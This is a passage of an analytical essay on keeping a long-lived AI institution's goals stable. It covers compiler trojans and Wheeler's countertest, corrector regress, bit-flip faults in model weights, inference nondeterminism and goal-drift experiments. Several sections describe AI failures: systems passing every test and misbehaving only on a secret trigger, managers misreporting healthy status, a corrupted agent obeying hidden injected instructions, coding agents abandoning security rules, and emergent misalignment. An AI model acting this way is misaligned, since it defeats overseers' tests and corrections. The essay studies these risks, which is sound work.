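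Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. Another was a deliberately corrupted compiler for the language Lisp. It translated a program for calculating factorials exactly as the uncorrupted version did, but it changed a login program. The method exposed the corruption because stage 2 matched the uncorrupted compiler and not the corrupted one.

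The test has several requirements:

- The tester needs the complete source code.
- Both compilers must interpret that source in the same way.
- The suspect compiler must be deterministic, so that it always produces the same output from the same input.
- The tester needs good reason to trust the equipment that runs the test and compares the results.
- The second compiler may have defects, or even hidden code of its own, but these must not affect this particular translation.

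Wheeler argues that the method can work even though Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often share mistakes. Their programs had to handle a million different inputs, whereas here only one input matters, the source of the compiler under test. To defeat the test, both compilers would also need the same self-copying flaw, which is extremely unlikely to happen by accident. An attacker could plant it in both, but would have to know in advance which second compiler the tester would use. The tester could choose a secret one, or one so old that nobody could have prepared it to recognize the newer compiler. Wheeler compares the resulting evidence to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one, and notes that further tests with other compilers can strengthen it.

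This is a good way for a long-lived institution to check the programs that count votes, calculate checksums and load files. But it requires tools with separate histories, and an institution that controlled the whole world would eventually have made all its own tools, so it would have to deliberately keep some of them separate. The founders could, for example, store an old compiler on glass plates, along with instructions for building a machine to run it.

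The method is harder to apply to a neural network, whose weights have no readable source. The closest equivalent is probably the training program and its data. If the institution made training exactly repeatable, it could train the network again on independent equipment and compare the weights. A match would be evidence that the weights came from the stated data, but somebody would still have to determine whether that data produced the intended goal. Wheeler's test has the same limit, because it can show that an executable matches its source but not that the source is harmless.

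### What corrects the corrector?

Some critics of the idea that people could control a self-sustaining AI object more generally that adding controllers leads to an infinite regress. A controller is supposed to correct errors in the AI, but something else has to correct errors in the controller, and something else again has to correct errors in that.

Gács's self-repairing cellular automaton shows that the regress can be overcome when faults are random. Sandberg and Armstrong's proposed higher-level system, which replaces faulty copy managers, offers a similar solution. They apply their copying theorem to the managers as well, so the number of managers should also grow with the logarithm of time. The whole system becomes a tree that occasionally adds a layer but has only finitely many layers at any given time.

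The arithmetic is the same as for storage sites. If six independent managers each failed as often as a site, the chance of all six failing together in a trillion years would be about 0.04%.

This calculation assumes that the other parts of the system can detect a failed manager. A manager that misreports may look healthy and report that its neighbors are faulty, and a higher layer that accepted these reports would replace good managers with bad ones. The managers could check each other instead of relying on a single system at the top. But if up to *f* of them may give different answers to different partners, the group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to guarantee agreement. This assumes that fewer than a third of the managers misreport at the same time, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring that none ever do, unless a shared defect corrupts them all.

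One commenter proposed ending the regress with a controller that never changes. The controller's goals would be inseparable from its intelligence, redundant copies would keep it fixed, and it would direct other systems that could learn and adapt. Redundancy could protect the controller's bits from accidental change. But the commenter recognizes that the proposal amounts to claiming that an AI can learn new information without ever changing its goals, which is a large part of what the critics deny.

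Even a perfectly preserved controller needs other machinery to load it, run it and supply it with information about the world. Wheeler describes how a computer could show inspectors a clean executable while running a different one. Inspectors can counter this by shutting the computer down and reading its storage directly, or by including the operating system in the test. Both measures leave fewer places to hide malicious code. False information about the outside world is harder to rule out, and it could lead even an unaltered controller to make bad decisions.

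*AGI and Lock-in* relies on the motives of the AI systems that do the correcting. It argues that aligned systems would pursue the institution's goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human. They would sometimes make "accidental mistakes", but would never take actions optimized to destabilize the institution.

The calculations depend heavily on whether errors are accidental or deliberate. Other systems can usually correct accidental, scattered mistakes, but an attacker looks for a weakness that defeats all the checks at once. Thompson's attack needed two precisely matched additions to the compiler, which random bit flips would practically never have produced.

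But the paper's definition of an aligned system rules out such attacks, so the argument can't show that any particular corrector is aligned. The institution has to find that out by testing. The paper suggests simulating important situations, using testers at least as capable as the system under test, and designing the tests so the system can't tell them from real events.

The paper also acknowledges that testers may be unable to produce some inputs, such as the prime factors of a very large number, which are easy to verify but extremely hard to find. A system could behave well in every test and badly only after somebody presented the right factors. The paper proposes supervising a system closely whenever it receives an unprecedented input, and using tools that interpret its internal computations. These would probably help, but the supervisors and tools would be part of the correction machinery,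 so they would need to be checked too.

Testing could corrupt the testers too, if it exposed them to the same information that corrupted the system. The paper proposes that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and reset everyone to an earlier state. This can be much safer than a majority vote. Suppose one alarm is enough to trigger a reset, and each of 20 testers independently misses a corrupted system 10% of the time. The chance that all 20 miss it is 10⁻²⁰. If each tester also independently gives a false alarm 1% of the time, the institution will reset a healthy system in about 18% of tests, which may be acceptable if resets cause little disruption.

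The figure of 10⁻²⁰ holds only if the testers' mistakes are independent, but some corrupted systems may fool every tester, just as there were some questions that no model in Chen's study could answer.

These replies weaken the assumption that the corrector is honest, but none removes it. The tree needs a reliable way to recognize bad managers, the fixed controller needs honest machinery around it, and the aligned agents need someone to establish that they are aligned. An institution could probably make each of these conditions very likely to hold for a long time, but none of the replies gives a reason to think the remaining risk is as low as 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per day, the most a trillion-year guarantee allows.

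### Flaws that copy themselves

The storage calculations treat each uncorrected error as a separate loss. An error that copies itself can do far more damage. If every affected site passed a flaw to one other site each day, the number of affected sites would double daily and could grow from one to a million in 20 days.

More copies can then increase the risk. Suppose that each site has a 10⁻²⁰ chance per day of developing a flaw that spreads to all the others and escapes every check. The chance of this happening within a trillion years is about 0.002% with six sites and about 97% with a million, because the flaw has many more places to start.

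Defects in repair machinery can spread, as they have in bacteria. Mutator strains mutate unusually fast because their DNA repair or copying is faulty. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved from a common ancestor for more than 73,000 generations, according to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*. Strains with defective DNA repair took over six of them, as *The Mutator Phenotype* reports.

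Most of the extra mutations are harmful or have no effect, but a few are useful. When a mutator acquires a useful mutation, its descendants inherit both that mutation and the repair defect, so the two spread together, which biologists call hitchhiking. *Mutational Spectrum Drives the Rise of Mutator Bacteria* explains that hitchhiking requires useful mutations with substantial effects and bacteria that don't exchange genes with each other, since an exchange could separate the useful mutation from the defect.

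Mutators can also persist without taking over. Ramiro, Durão and colleagues (2020), in *Low mutational load and high mutation rate variation in gut commensal bacteria*, followed *E. coli* living in the guts of mice. Some strains developed defects in the machinery that copies and proofreads DNA, and mutated about 1,000 times as fast as normal. These strains coexisted with slower-mutating ones for over 1,000 generations.

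But a high mutation rate is not always an advantage. In *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) engineered strains with four different mutation rates, up to 100 times normal, and let them evolve for 3,000 generations. High mutation rates limited how well the bacteria adapted.

Something like hitchhiking could happen among an institution's computers. Suppose one site speeds up its software by skipping a check. If other sites adopt the fastest version, the missing check spreads with it, and later errors are more likely to go undetected. The institution could prevent this by restoring each component separately from a fixed reference, which would separate the useful change from the defect, much as gene exchange does in bacteria. A file that never changes is even safer, because no version of it can gain an advantage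 over the others.

*AGI and Lock-in* predicts that supervision, testing and frequent resets will limit variation among AI systems and reveal any bug that replicates itself. That seems right for most bugs, but bugs that weaken supervision are the hardest for supervisors to notice.

### Why repair may stop improving

Natural selection has not made DNA copying perfect, although most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* describes one explanation, the drift-barrier hypothesis. Selection favors more accurate copying, but each improvement leaves fewer errors to remove, so the next one brings a smaller advantage. Eventually the advantage is so small that genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is, outweighs it. Drift is stronger in small populations, so the hypothesis predicts higher mutation rates in them.

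Across life as a whole, mutation rates fall roughly in proportion as effective population size rises, over a thousandfold range. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* points out that the evidence is less clear within narrower groups such as mammals. Other factors also influence mutation rates. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* reports that human mutation rates are among the highest known per generation but among the lowest per cell division.

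The hypothesis also implies that when one layer of repair improves, the others can get worse without much effect on survival, because selection acts on the total error rate. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that bacteria evolved lower mutation rates even after researchers had deleted one of their repair systems, which suggests that the other systems had room to improve. This fits the idea that selection on each layer depends on how well the others work.

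An institution can hold its repair systems to a far stricter target than immediate survival requires, without waiting for selection to improve them. But it has to measure each layer separately, because a layer can fail without changing the final result. Suppose the voting software silently stops using two of the seven copies of each bit in the petabyte archive described earlier. The daily votes will almost certainly still return the right answer for billions of years, so an operator who checks only whether the restored file is correct would have no warning. But the risk of an error over a trillion years will rise from 5 × 10⁻¹² to about 9%.

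### Cryptographic checks get weaker with age

A checksum can become easier to forge over time, even if it still detects random damage equally well. A forger searches for a different file with the same checksum, and faster computers or new mathematics may make that search practical. Wheeler therefore recommends using several hash algorithms, the methods that calculate checksums, in case someone breaks one. Wheeler used one called SHA-1 to identify the paper's test files. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 checksum. Matching an existing file is harder, but the result showed that SHA-1 was no longer secure.

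Digital signatures, which can show that an update is authorized, face a similar problem. RSA signatures depend on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. An attacker who finds the factors can sign a false update that every site will accept as genuine. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 it rose to 896 bits, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Standards bodies have retired 1,024-bit keys. Longer keys are much harder to break, but nobody can calculate how long they will remain secure against methods that don't exist yet.

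An institution can replace each algorithm before anyone breaks it, but each replacement is an authorized change to the correction machinery. One replacement every 30 years would add up to about 33 billion in a trillion years. To keep the total risk of letting in a false reference below 1%, each replacement's chance of doing so would have to be less than about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

For a goal file that never changes, the institution could avoid most of this by comparing whole copies bit by bit, which takes little time for a few terabytes and needs no cryptography. But if the copies disagreed, somebody would still have to decide which to trust.

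## Converting bit errors into errors of behavior

The calculations so far count wrong bits, but the founders of an institution care about wrong actions, and no fixed formula converts one into the other. A single wrong bit may have no effect on an AI's behavior, or it may leave the AI unable to write a sentence.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the power of 2), and seven give the fraction, which sets the digits. The format can't represent 0.01 exactly, so a computer stores a weight of 0.01 as the nearest available value, 1.28125 × 2⁻⁷, or about 0.01001. The table shows how flipping one bit changes this weight.

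| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01007, a change of about 0.6% |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.0139 |
| Sign bit | −0.01001 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.02 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Highest exponent bit | 3 × 10³⁶ |

Each of these counts as one error in a storage calculation, but the first is about as small as a rounding error, and the last makes the weight dozens of orders of magnitude larger than any sensible value. Other formats limit the damage. In float16, which has only five exponent bits, the worst flip turns 0.01 into about 655.

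These differences matter most for running copies, because they usually have less protection than the archive. At the flip rate Finnveden assumed, a two-terabyte network in memory without error correction would have about 240 random flips a day, and about 15 of them would hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. The memory in modern AI chips corrects most single flips. *ReaLM* (2025) therefore treats memory faults as solvable with error-correcting codes and studies errors in computation instead.

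### Random faults in running models

Reliability researchers corrupt models on purpose to find out how often such errors change their answers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single random bits in three open models with about four to nine billion weights each, and ran them on 13 sets of test questions. On average the flips did little harm, lowering accuracy by at most about four percentage points on multiple-choice questions and five on mathematics and programming. Huang and colleagues found that later layers often even out a disturbed value before it reaches the output. Faults in the last three or four layers did more harm because little computation follows them.

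The position of the flipped bit mattered much more. In a test using the float16 number format, one model answered 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly when it ran without faults. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a value the model had calculated lowered its accuracy to 63%, but flips in every other position left it above 80%. Of the formats the researchers compared, bfloat16 recovered worst.

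Another of their tests shows that the number of changed bits is a poor predictor of lost accuracy. They converted all the weights in one type of layer, and the values those layers process, to coarser 8-bit integers. This slightly changed a large share of the model's numbers, but accuracy on the same questions fell by only about one point, compared with 21 points for one badly placed bit flip.

An AI agent's wrong answer can have further consequences, unlike a wrong answer to a test question, because the agent acts on its answers and then responds to the results. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, compared more than 2,400 normal runs of AI agents with more than 4,300 in which they had flipped two bits of one random weight. They chose two flips because the error-correcting memory in current chips can repair one. The flips reduced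 the agents' accuracy in controlling a simulated smart home from 75.6% to 71.4%.

Some of the corrupted agents repeated a single token (a word or part of a word) until they reached their output limit, and none of these completed its task. Others issued commands in the wrong format. With two of the three models, about a quarter of the runs with such commands still succeeded, because the agent tried again after noticing that nothing had happened or checking the required format. With the third model, only 3% of such runs succeeded.

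A few faults were harder to notice because the agent still wrote fluently and used the right format, but misread a number or changed a transaction without a good reason. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its input, and ran the same corrupted model on a full set of tests. It completed 58% of its tasks, compared with 56% for the intact model, but it obeyed the hidden instructions in 43% of cases, compared with 31%. In tests set in a simulated Slack workspace, it obeyed them in 92% of cases, compared with 57%.

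The researchers picked this fault because it had already caused a failure, so it is not typical. On average across all the random faults, the agents were about as easy to mislead as before. But rare faults matter to a long-lived institution, and an AI with this one would have passed any test that measured only how well it did its job.

### Weights that matter far more than others

Random tests can also miss the most damaging faults, because a few weights matter far more than the rest. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing just one of these "super weights" could destroy a model's ability to generate text.

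Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on two OLMo models, using the super weights that Yu and colleagues had located. They measured perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Setting the super weights to zero raised the larger model's perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000 and the smaller model's about 3,700-fold. They confirmed the collapse in three other models. Flipping a single bit can have nearly the same effect as setting a weight to zero, as the table shows for the second-highest exponent bit.

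In the smaller model, which has 1.28 billion weights, nine positions produced the largest spikes in the network's internal values for all 1,000 texts the researchers tried. A random bit flip has about a 1 in 140 million chance of hitting one of those nine. An experiment with a few thousand random faults will therefore almost never hit one, so its average will not reflect the effect of errors there.

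Engineers also can't use a simple rule to find the critical weights in every model. Subramanian and colleagues chose weights by size alone in five other models, and setting those weights to zero had no measurable effect. This hardly matters in an archive, because the institution can protect every weight equally. A model that suddenly produces nonsense is also easy to detect and reload. The subtle fault that Rubey and colleagues found is probably more dangerous to an institution than the loss of a super weight, although it did far less damage to the model's general ability.

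### Worse answers from intact weights

Silently faulty processors and ordinary software bugs can also change behavior, even when the weights contain no errors. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude complained that its answers had become worse. The company traced the problem to three bugs, which McAllister (2025) describes in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*.

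The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second bug, a wrong server setting, occasionally made very unlikely tokens seem likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

The third bug was in a compiler. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and other software then chooses among the more likely ones. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the software sometimes excluded the most likely token from the choice. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. When they removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, they exposed a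 deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. Whether the fault appeared could depend on which operations ran before it, or on whether debugging tools were on.

All three bugs were in the systems around the model, so a checksum of the stored weights would not have detected them. Anthropic's quality tests also missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which limits the damage from a small fault but can make the fault harder to find.

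Using different equipment at each site, which earlier looked like good protection for stored files, creates extra work when the sites also run the model, because the software for each kind of machine has to produce equivalent results. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that the company has to validate every infrastructure change on all of them.

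A few words of text can change a model's performance. In April 2026, users of the programming tool Claude Code were again complaining about quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes, none involving the weights or the servers that run the model. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning and added a line to the model's standing instructions to keep its answers short. A bug had also repeatedly deleted the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new line, but broader testing later found a 3% drop in scores on one test.

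### Different answers to the same question

Even without a bug, the same weights can give different answers to the same question, because the order of additions affects rounding when a model runs, just as it does in training. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds each of them to 1 separately, the result rounds back down to 1 both times.

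Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a machine processes together). They turned off all deliberate randomness, so each model always chose the token it calculated to be most likely. On one set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy still had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these setups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the two answers differed from that word on. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

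On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. Willison reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that Thinking Machines Lab identified this as the main reason answers vary. *GYROval* (2026) reports that in the lab's test, a model gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt. After engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical.

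*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the change reduced the model's processing speed by about 62% in the first version and 34% in a later one. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this is why operators use such methods mainly for debugging and verification. A dominant institution could easily accept the slowdown for its most important decisions.

Two answers in different words may serve a goal equally well, so not every difference is a mistake. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has a negligible effect when a model is nearly certain of the next token, and a significant one when a token's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore give the same answer to a clear case each time. But MacAskill's institution would reload its original AGI to settle doubtful cases, and in a close case the verdict could depend on server load.

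Checking is much easier when a system always produces the same bits from the same input, although identical answers can still be wrong. Engineers can run old and new software on millions of stored questions and investigate any difference. That would probably have caught the compiler bug sooner, if the test questions ran under the conditions that triggered it.

### Preserving a file and preserving the means to read it

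Archivists distinguish between bit preservation, which keeps a file's exact sequence of 0s and 1s, and preserving the ability to interpret the file. A library may have a flawless copy of an old document but no program that can open it. The usual remedies are migration, which converts the file to a current format, and emulation, which imitates the old computer in software so the original program can still run.

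A file of weights has the same problem. The 16 bits that represent 0.01 in bfloat16 represent about 1.04 in float16. If someone loaded a network in the wrong format, almost every weight would be wrong even though every bit was correct. The network's behavior also depends on a program that combines the weights in the right order, a table that converts text into tokens, rules for choosing the next token, and the model's standing instructions.

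*AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing a mind instead of a text. This could solve the problem of interpreting the values, but somebody still has to interpret the file that contains the mind.

An institution can store the program, the token table and an exact description of the arithmetic alongside the weights, and protect all of them with the same codes. It can then emulate the original machine, or use the emulator to test any faster replacement. This is probably enough to make the AI respond to a given input exactly as it did at the start. The emulator has to run on machines that don't exist yet, so engineers must rewrite part of it whenever the hardware changes, and check the new version against recorded inputs and outputs.

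### How rarely a decision can go wrong

An institution that wants to limit its risk of acting wrongly needs to know its behavioral error rate, the probability that a single decision departs from the intended goal. If it makes one important decision a second, it will make about 3 × 10¹⁹ of them in a trillion years. If each has the same small probability *r* of being an irreversible mistake, the total risk is about 3 × 10¹⁹ × *r*. To keep that below 1%, *r* has to be below about 3 × 10⁻²².

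For a million years, the limit is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. For a trillion years at a million decisions a second, it is 3 × 10⁻²⁸. Testing can't confirm rates this low. Even showing with 95% confidence that *r* is below 3 × 10⁻²² would require observing about 10²² decisions without an irreversible mistake, roughly 300 times as many as the institution will ever make.

No storage code provides such a rate, because a code only restores the original weights, and the original model also makes mistakes. In the study by Rubey and colleagues, smart-home agents failed 24.4% of their tasks with intact weights and 28.6% with corrupted ones, so corruption caused only a small part of the failures. More capable models fail less often, but better storage would not have prevented the failures that occurred with intact weights.

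### Which mistakes accumulate

Defenders of the trillion-year claim can reply that storage almost entirely removes one cause of mistakes, random bit flips, and was never supposed to prevent them all. With seven copies of each bit and daily repair, the risk of even one wrong bit in a petabyte over a trillion years was about 5 × 10⁻¹² if bits fail independently. On that assumption, the risk of bad behavior caused by random flips in the archive can't be higher than this, even if any wrong bit would be disastrous, so the institution doesn't need to know which bits are critical.

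They can also point out that most mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the institution makes one decision a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It then makes about 86 mistakes a day. If each takes a day on average to correct, about 86 will be awaiting correction at any time. That number doesn't grow over the years, so the mistakes don't add up to a drift in the institution's goal.

Mistakes accumulate when they alter the reference copy or disable repair, because later corrections then use the wrong standard or don't happen at all. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, the institution can meet the 1% limit only if fewer than about 3 in 10¹⁹ of its mistakes cause this kind of lasting damage.

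Good design can make this far easier. The institution could prevent the systems that make everyday decisions from changing the archive, and consider changes to the reference copy only once a century. There would then be 10¹⁰ opportunities for failure in a trillion years instead of 3 × 10¹⁹, and the allowed failure rate on each would rise to 10⁻¹². Requiring several panels to approve each change could achieve this rate, but like the testers discussed earlier, the panels might all miss the same errors. If somebody proposed a bad change every century and one in a billion fooled every panel, about ten would still get through in a trillion years.

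Everyday decisions could also do lasting harm without touching the archive. For example, a system that allocates electricity could cut off the repair machines, or a military system could start a war that destroys every site. Separate power supplies and limits on what each system can do would reduce these risks, but the institution would have to foresee how an ordinary decision could disable repair.

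Some mistakes that leave the archive intact may also accumulate. Reloading an AI from the reference copy erases any change in its weights, but also everything it has learned since the last reload, so an AI that has to keep what it learns can't return completely to its original state.

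## Limiting goal change caused by learning

An institution that acts in a changing world needs AI systems that learn, and learning can change a system's goals even when every stored bit is correct. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that error-correcting codes protect only storage and execution. It lists four causes of goal drift in people: hunger and other bodily conditions, aging, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Designers could probably build an AI unaffected by the first three. New information and arguments are harder to remove as a cause, because a system that runs power plants or settles disputes has to take in new facts and adjust its methods.

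### Where an AI keeps its goal

One possible design stores the goal in a file separate from the part of the system that learns. The learning part predicts the outcome of each action, and the file gives each predicted outcome a value. Many chess programs work roughly like this. However much such a program learns about openings, checkmate still counts as a win.

In the other design, the same weights contain the system's knowledge, habits and goals. Training changes the weights in whatever direction improves performance on the training data. If some weights affect both how a model writes code and how it treats people, a change that improves its code can also change how it treats people. Today's language models work this way, and human brains seem to as well.

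A reader of the forum version asked whether the first design, the values-file, would make the paper's elaborate institution unnecessary. Finnveden replied that it would make the section on goal drift mostly irrelevant, but that most of the other sections would still matter. With a values-file, the storage argument would almost be enough to show that the goal could last. Finnveden added that the paper was mostly written with the second design in mind.

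### When the concepts in a goal change

A chess program's goal stays well defined because the rules of chess fix the meaning of checkmate. A goal about the wider world depends on the AI's ontology, the things and states in its model of the world. Learning can replace that model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it has to work out what its goal now means.

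De Blanc proposes translating the goal through a map between the old and new models. Let *U*(*i*) be the value of state *i* in the old model, and φ(*i*, *j*) the probability that state *j* in the new model corresponds to it. The value of new state *j* is then the sum of *U*(*i*) × φ(*i*, *j*) over all old states. A program searches for the map that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions.

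In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. It then learns that there are five cells. The best map matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divides the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third. The agent's goal is therefore still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

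The answer is less obvious if the founders wanted the agent to stand in the third of the four cells. They could have meant "two steps from the left end" or "one step from the right end", which are the same cell in a corridor of four but the third and fourth cells in a corridor of five. De Blanc's map gives the fourth cell a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth, whichever the founders had meant.

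A values-file doesn't prevent this problem, because the learning part of the system determines what the file's terms refer to. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and takes too much computation for large models. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate those inputs instead of changing the world.

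### What the codes were meant to do

Shulman debated the limits of error correction online with Remmelt Ellen, who argues that nobody can keep AGI safe in the long run. Ellen draws on the work of Forrest Landry, who also contributed to the replies. Shulman had earlier argued that error-correcting codes could keep a space probe's instructions intact. Ellen objected that an AGI that learns keeps producing new code, and that its interactions with its surroundings introduce errors that nobody can detect and correct.

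Shulman answered that this overstated the role of the codes. They keep the same programs available for eons, and those programs, which may themselves learn to varying degrees, can evaluate later changes. Shulman agreed that codes do not cover every change that learning could cause, but thought such changes might preserve a system's properties, good or terrible, for other reasons. Ellen asked what these reasons were, but the discussion moved on to other methods of making AI safe.

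Ellen thought that if a probe were adaptable enough to found new civilizations, no one could usefully compare its code with the original, and that designs that mutated freely might spread faster than designs that kept checking themselves. Landry doubted that a short directive could control a vast optimizing system, and compared this to one person trying to command an auditorium of 100,000 people yelling at one another. Landry also argued that any procedure for aligning an AGI resembles error correction, so the limits of error correction apply to every such procedure.

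Ellen is right that a bit-by-bit comparison is useless for new code, but Shulman's proposal does not need one. It has the old program evaluate the new one, much as a court can apply an old constitution to a new law. The point about faster-spreading designs matters most where there are rivals, and *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with no rivals of comparable strength. Landry's general argument seems too hasty, because a code's distance limits how many errors it can correct, but no such formula limits what a reviewer can understand. No theorem guarantees that a reviewer's verdict is correct either, so the dispute depends on how reliably a preserved program can judge a changed one.

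### Drift when the weights stay the same

An AI agent can drift from its goal within a single task, even if nobody changes its weights or its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favored the other goal but never ordered it to switch. A drift score from 0 to 1 measured how far its investments moved away from the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

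When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents that were supposed to maximize profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93. The drift almost disappeared when the instructions told them to completely ignore emissions. In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it kept slightly too many of its old stocks.

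The agents may have drifted mainly because they imitated their own earlier behavior. Filling the record with meaningless replies made them drift more, but adding the same amount of text as a single repeated token had little effect. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar simulation with seven newer model variants and found practically no drift over 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some seemed to recognize the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the right goal.

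Agents can also drift toward values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents a written rule and 12 programming tasks, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. One rule was to skip a repeated security check to save time. GPT-5 mini followed it at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in all ten runs. Two of the three agents drifted mostly toward security and privacy, and rarely away from them. This suggests that goals trained into the weights may last longer than goals given in written instructions, but the third agent gave up a privacy rule under similar pressure.

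*The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a different kind of failure in much longer runs, of more than 20 million tokens, in which AI agents managed a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went badly off course and rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly connected to whether the agent had filled its context window, the amount of text it can consider at once.

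### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of insecure code. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. There was no error in the data or in how the software processed it, but the model had apparently learned something more general than how to write bad code.

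Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and evaluated over a million answers. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs, and three others in one of two. The same training can therefore have different effects on different models, and even on the same model when it is repeated.

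How much fine-tuning changes a model's behavior depends on the training data as well as the model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior on other subjects. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Schreiber and Goldstein had found that larger models were more susceptible, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

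Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, the model that hardly changed, left the main pathway for combining information between tokens untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may have limited how much the model changed. If so, designers might reduce drift by choosing which parts of a network can learn, without having to separate the goal completely from the rest of the network. But this is only one possible explanation for the result from one model.

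A more direct method also looks promising. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and seems to carry the broad misalignment. Removing those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. An institution could use this method only against shifts whose internal pattern it had already found.

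These experiments are good evidence that drift can happen, and they are useful for comparing remedies. They are weak evidence of how often a future AGI would drift, because newer agents resisted pressure that had changed older ones, and an institution could choose its designs for stability. But short tests can't establish very low rates either. Observing no drift in 240 runs gives a 95% upper limit on the drift rate of about 1.3% per run, and only for runs of the same kind. Such a result can't show that drift stays below the trillion-year limit of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ per day.

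### How often a checker can miss a shift

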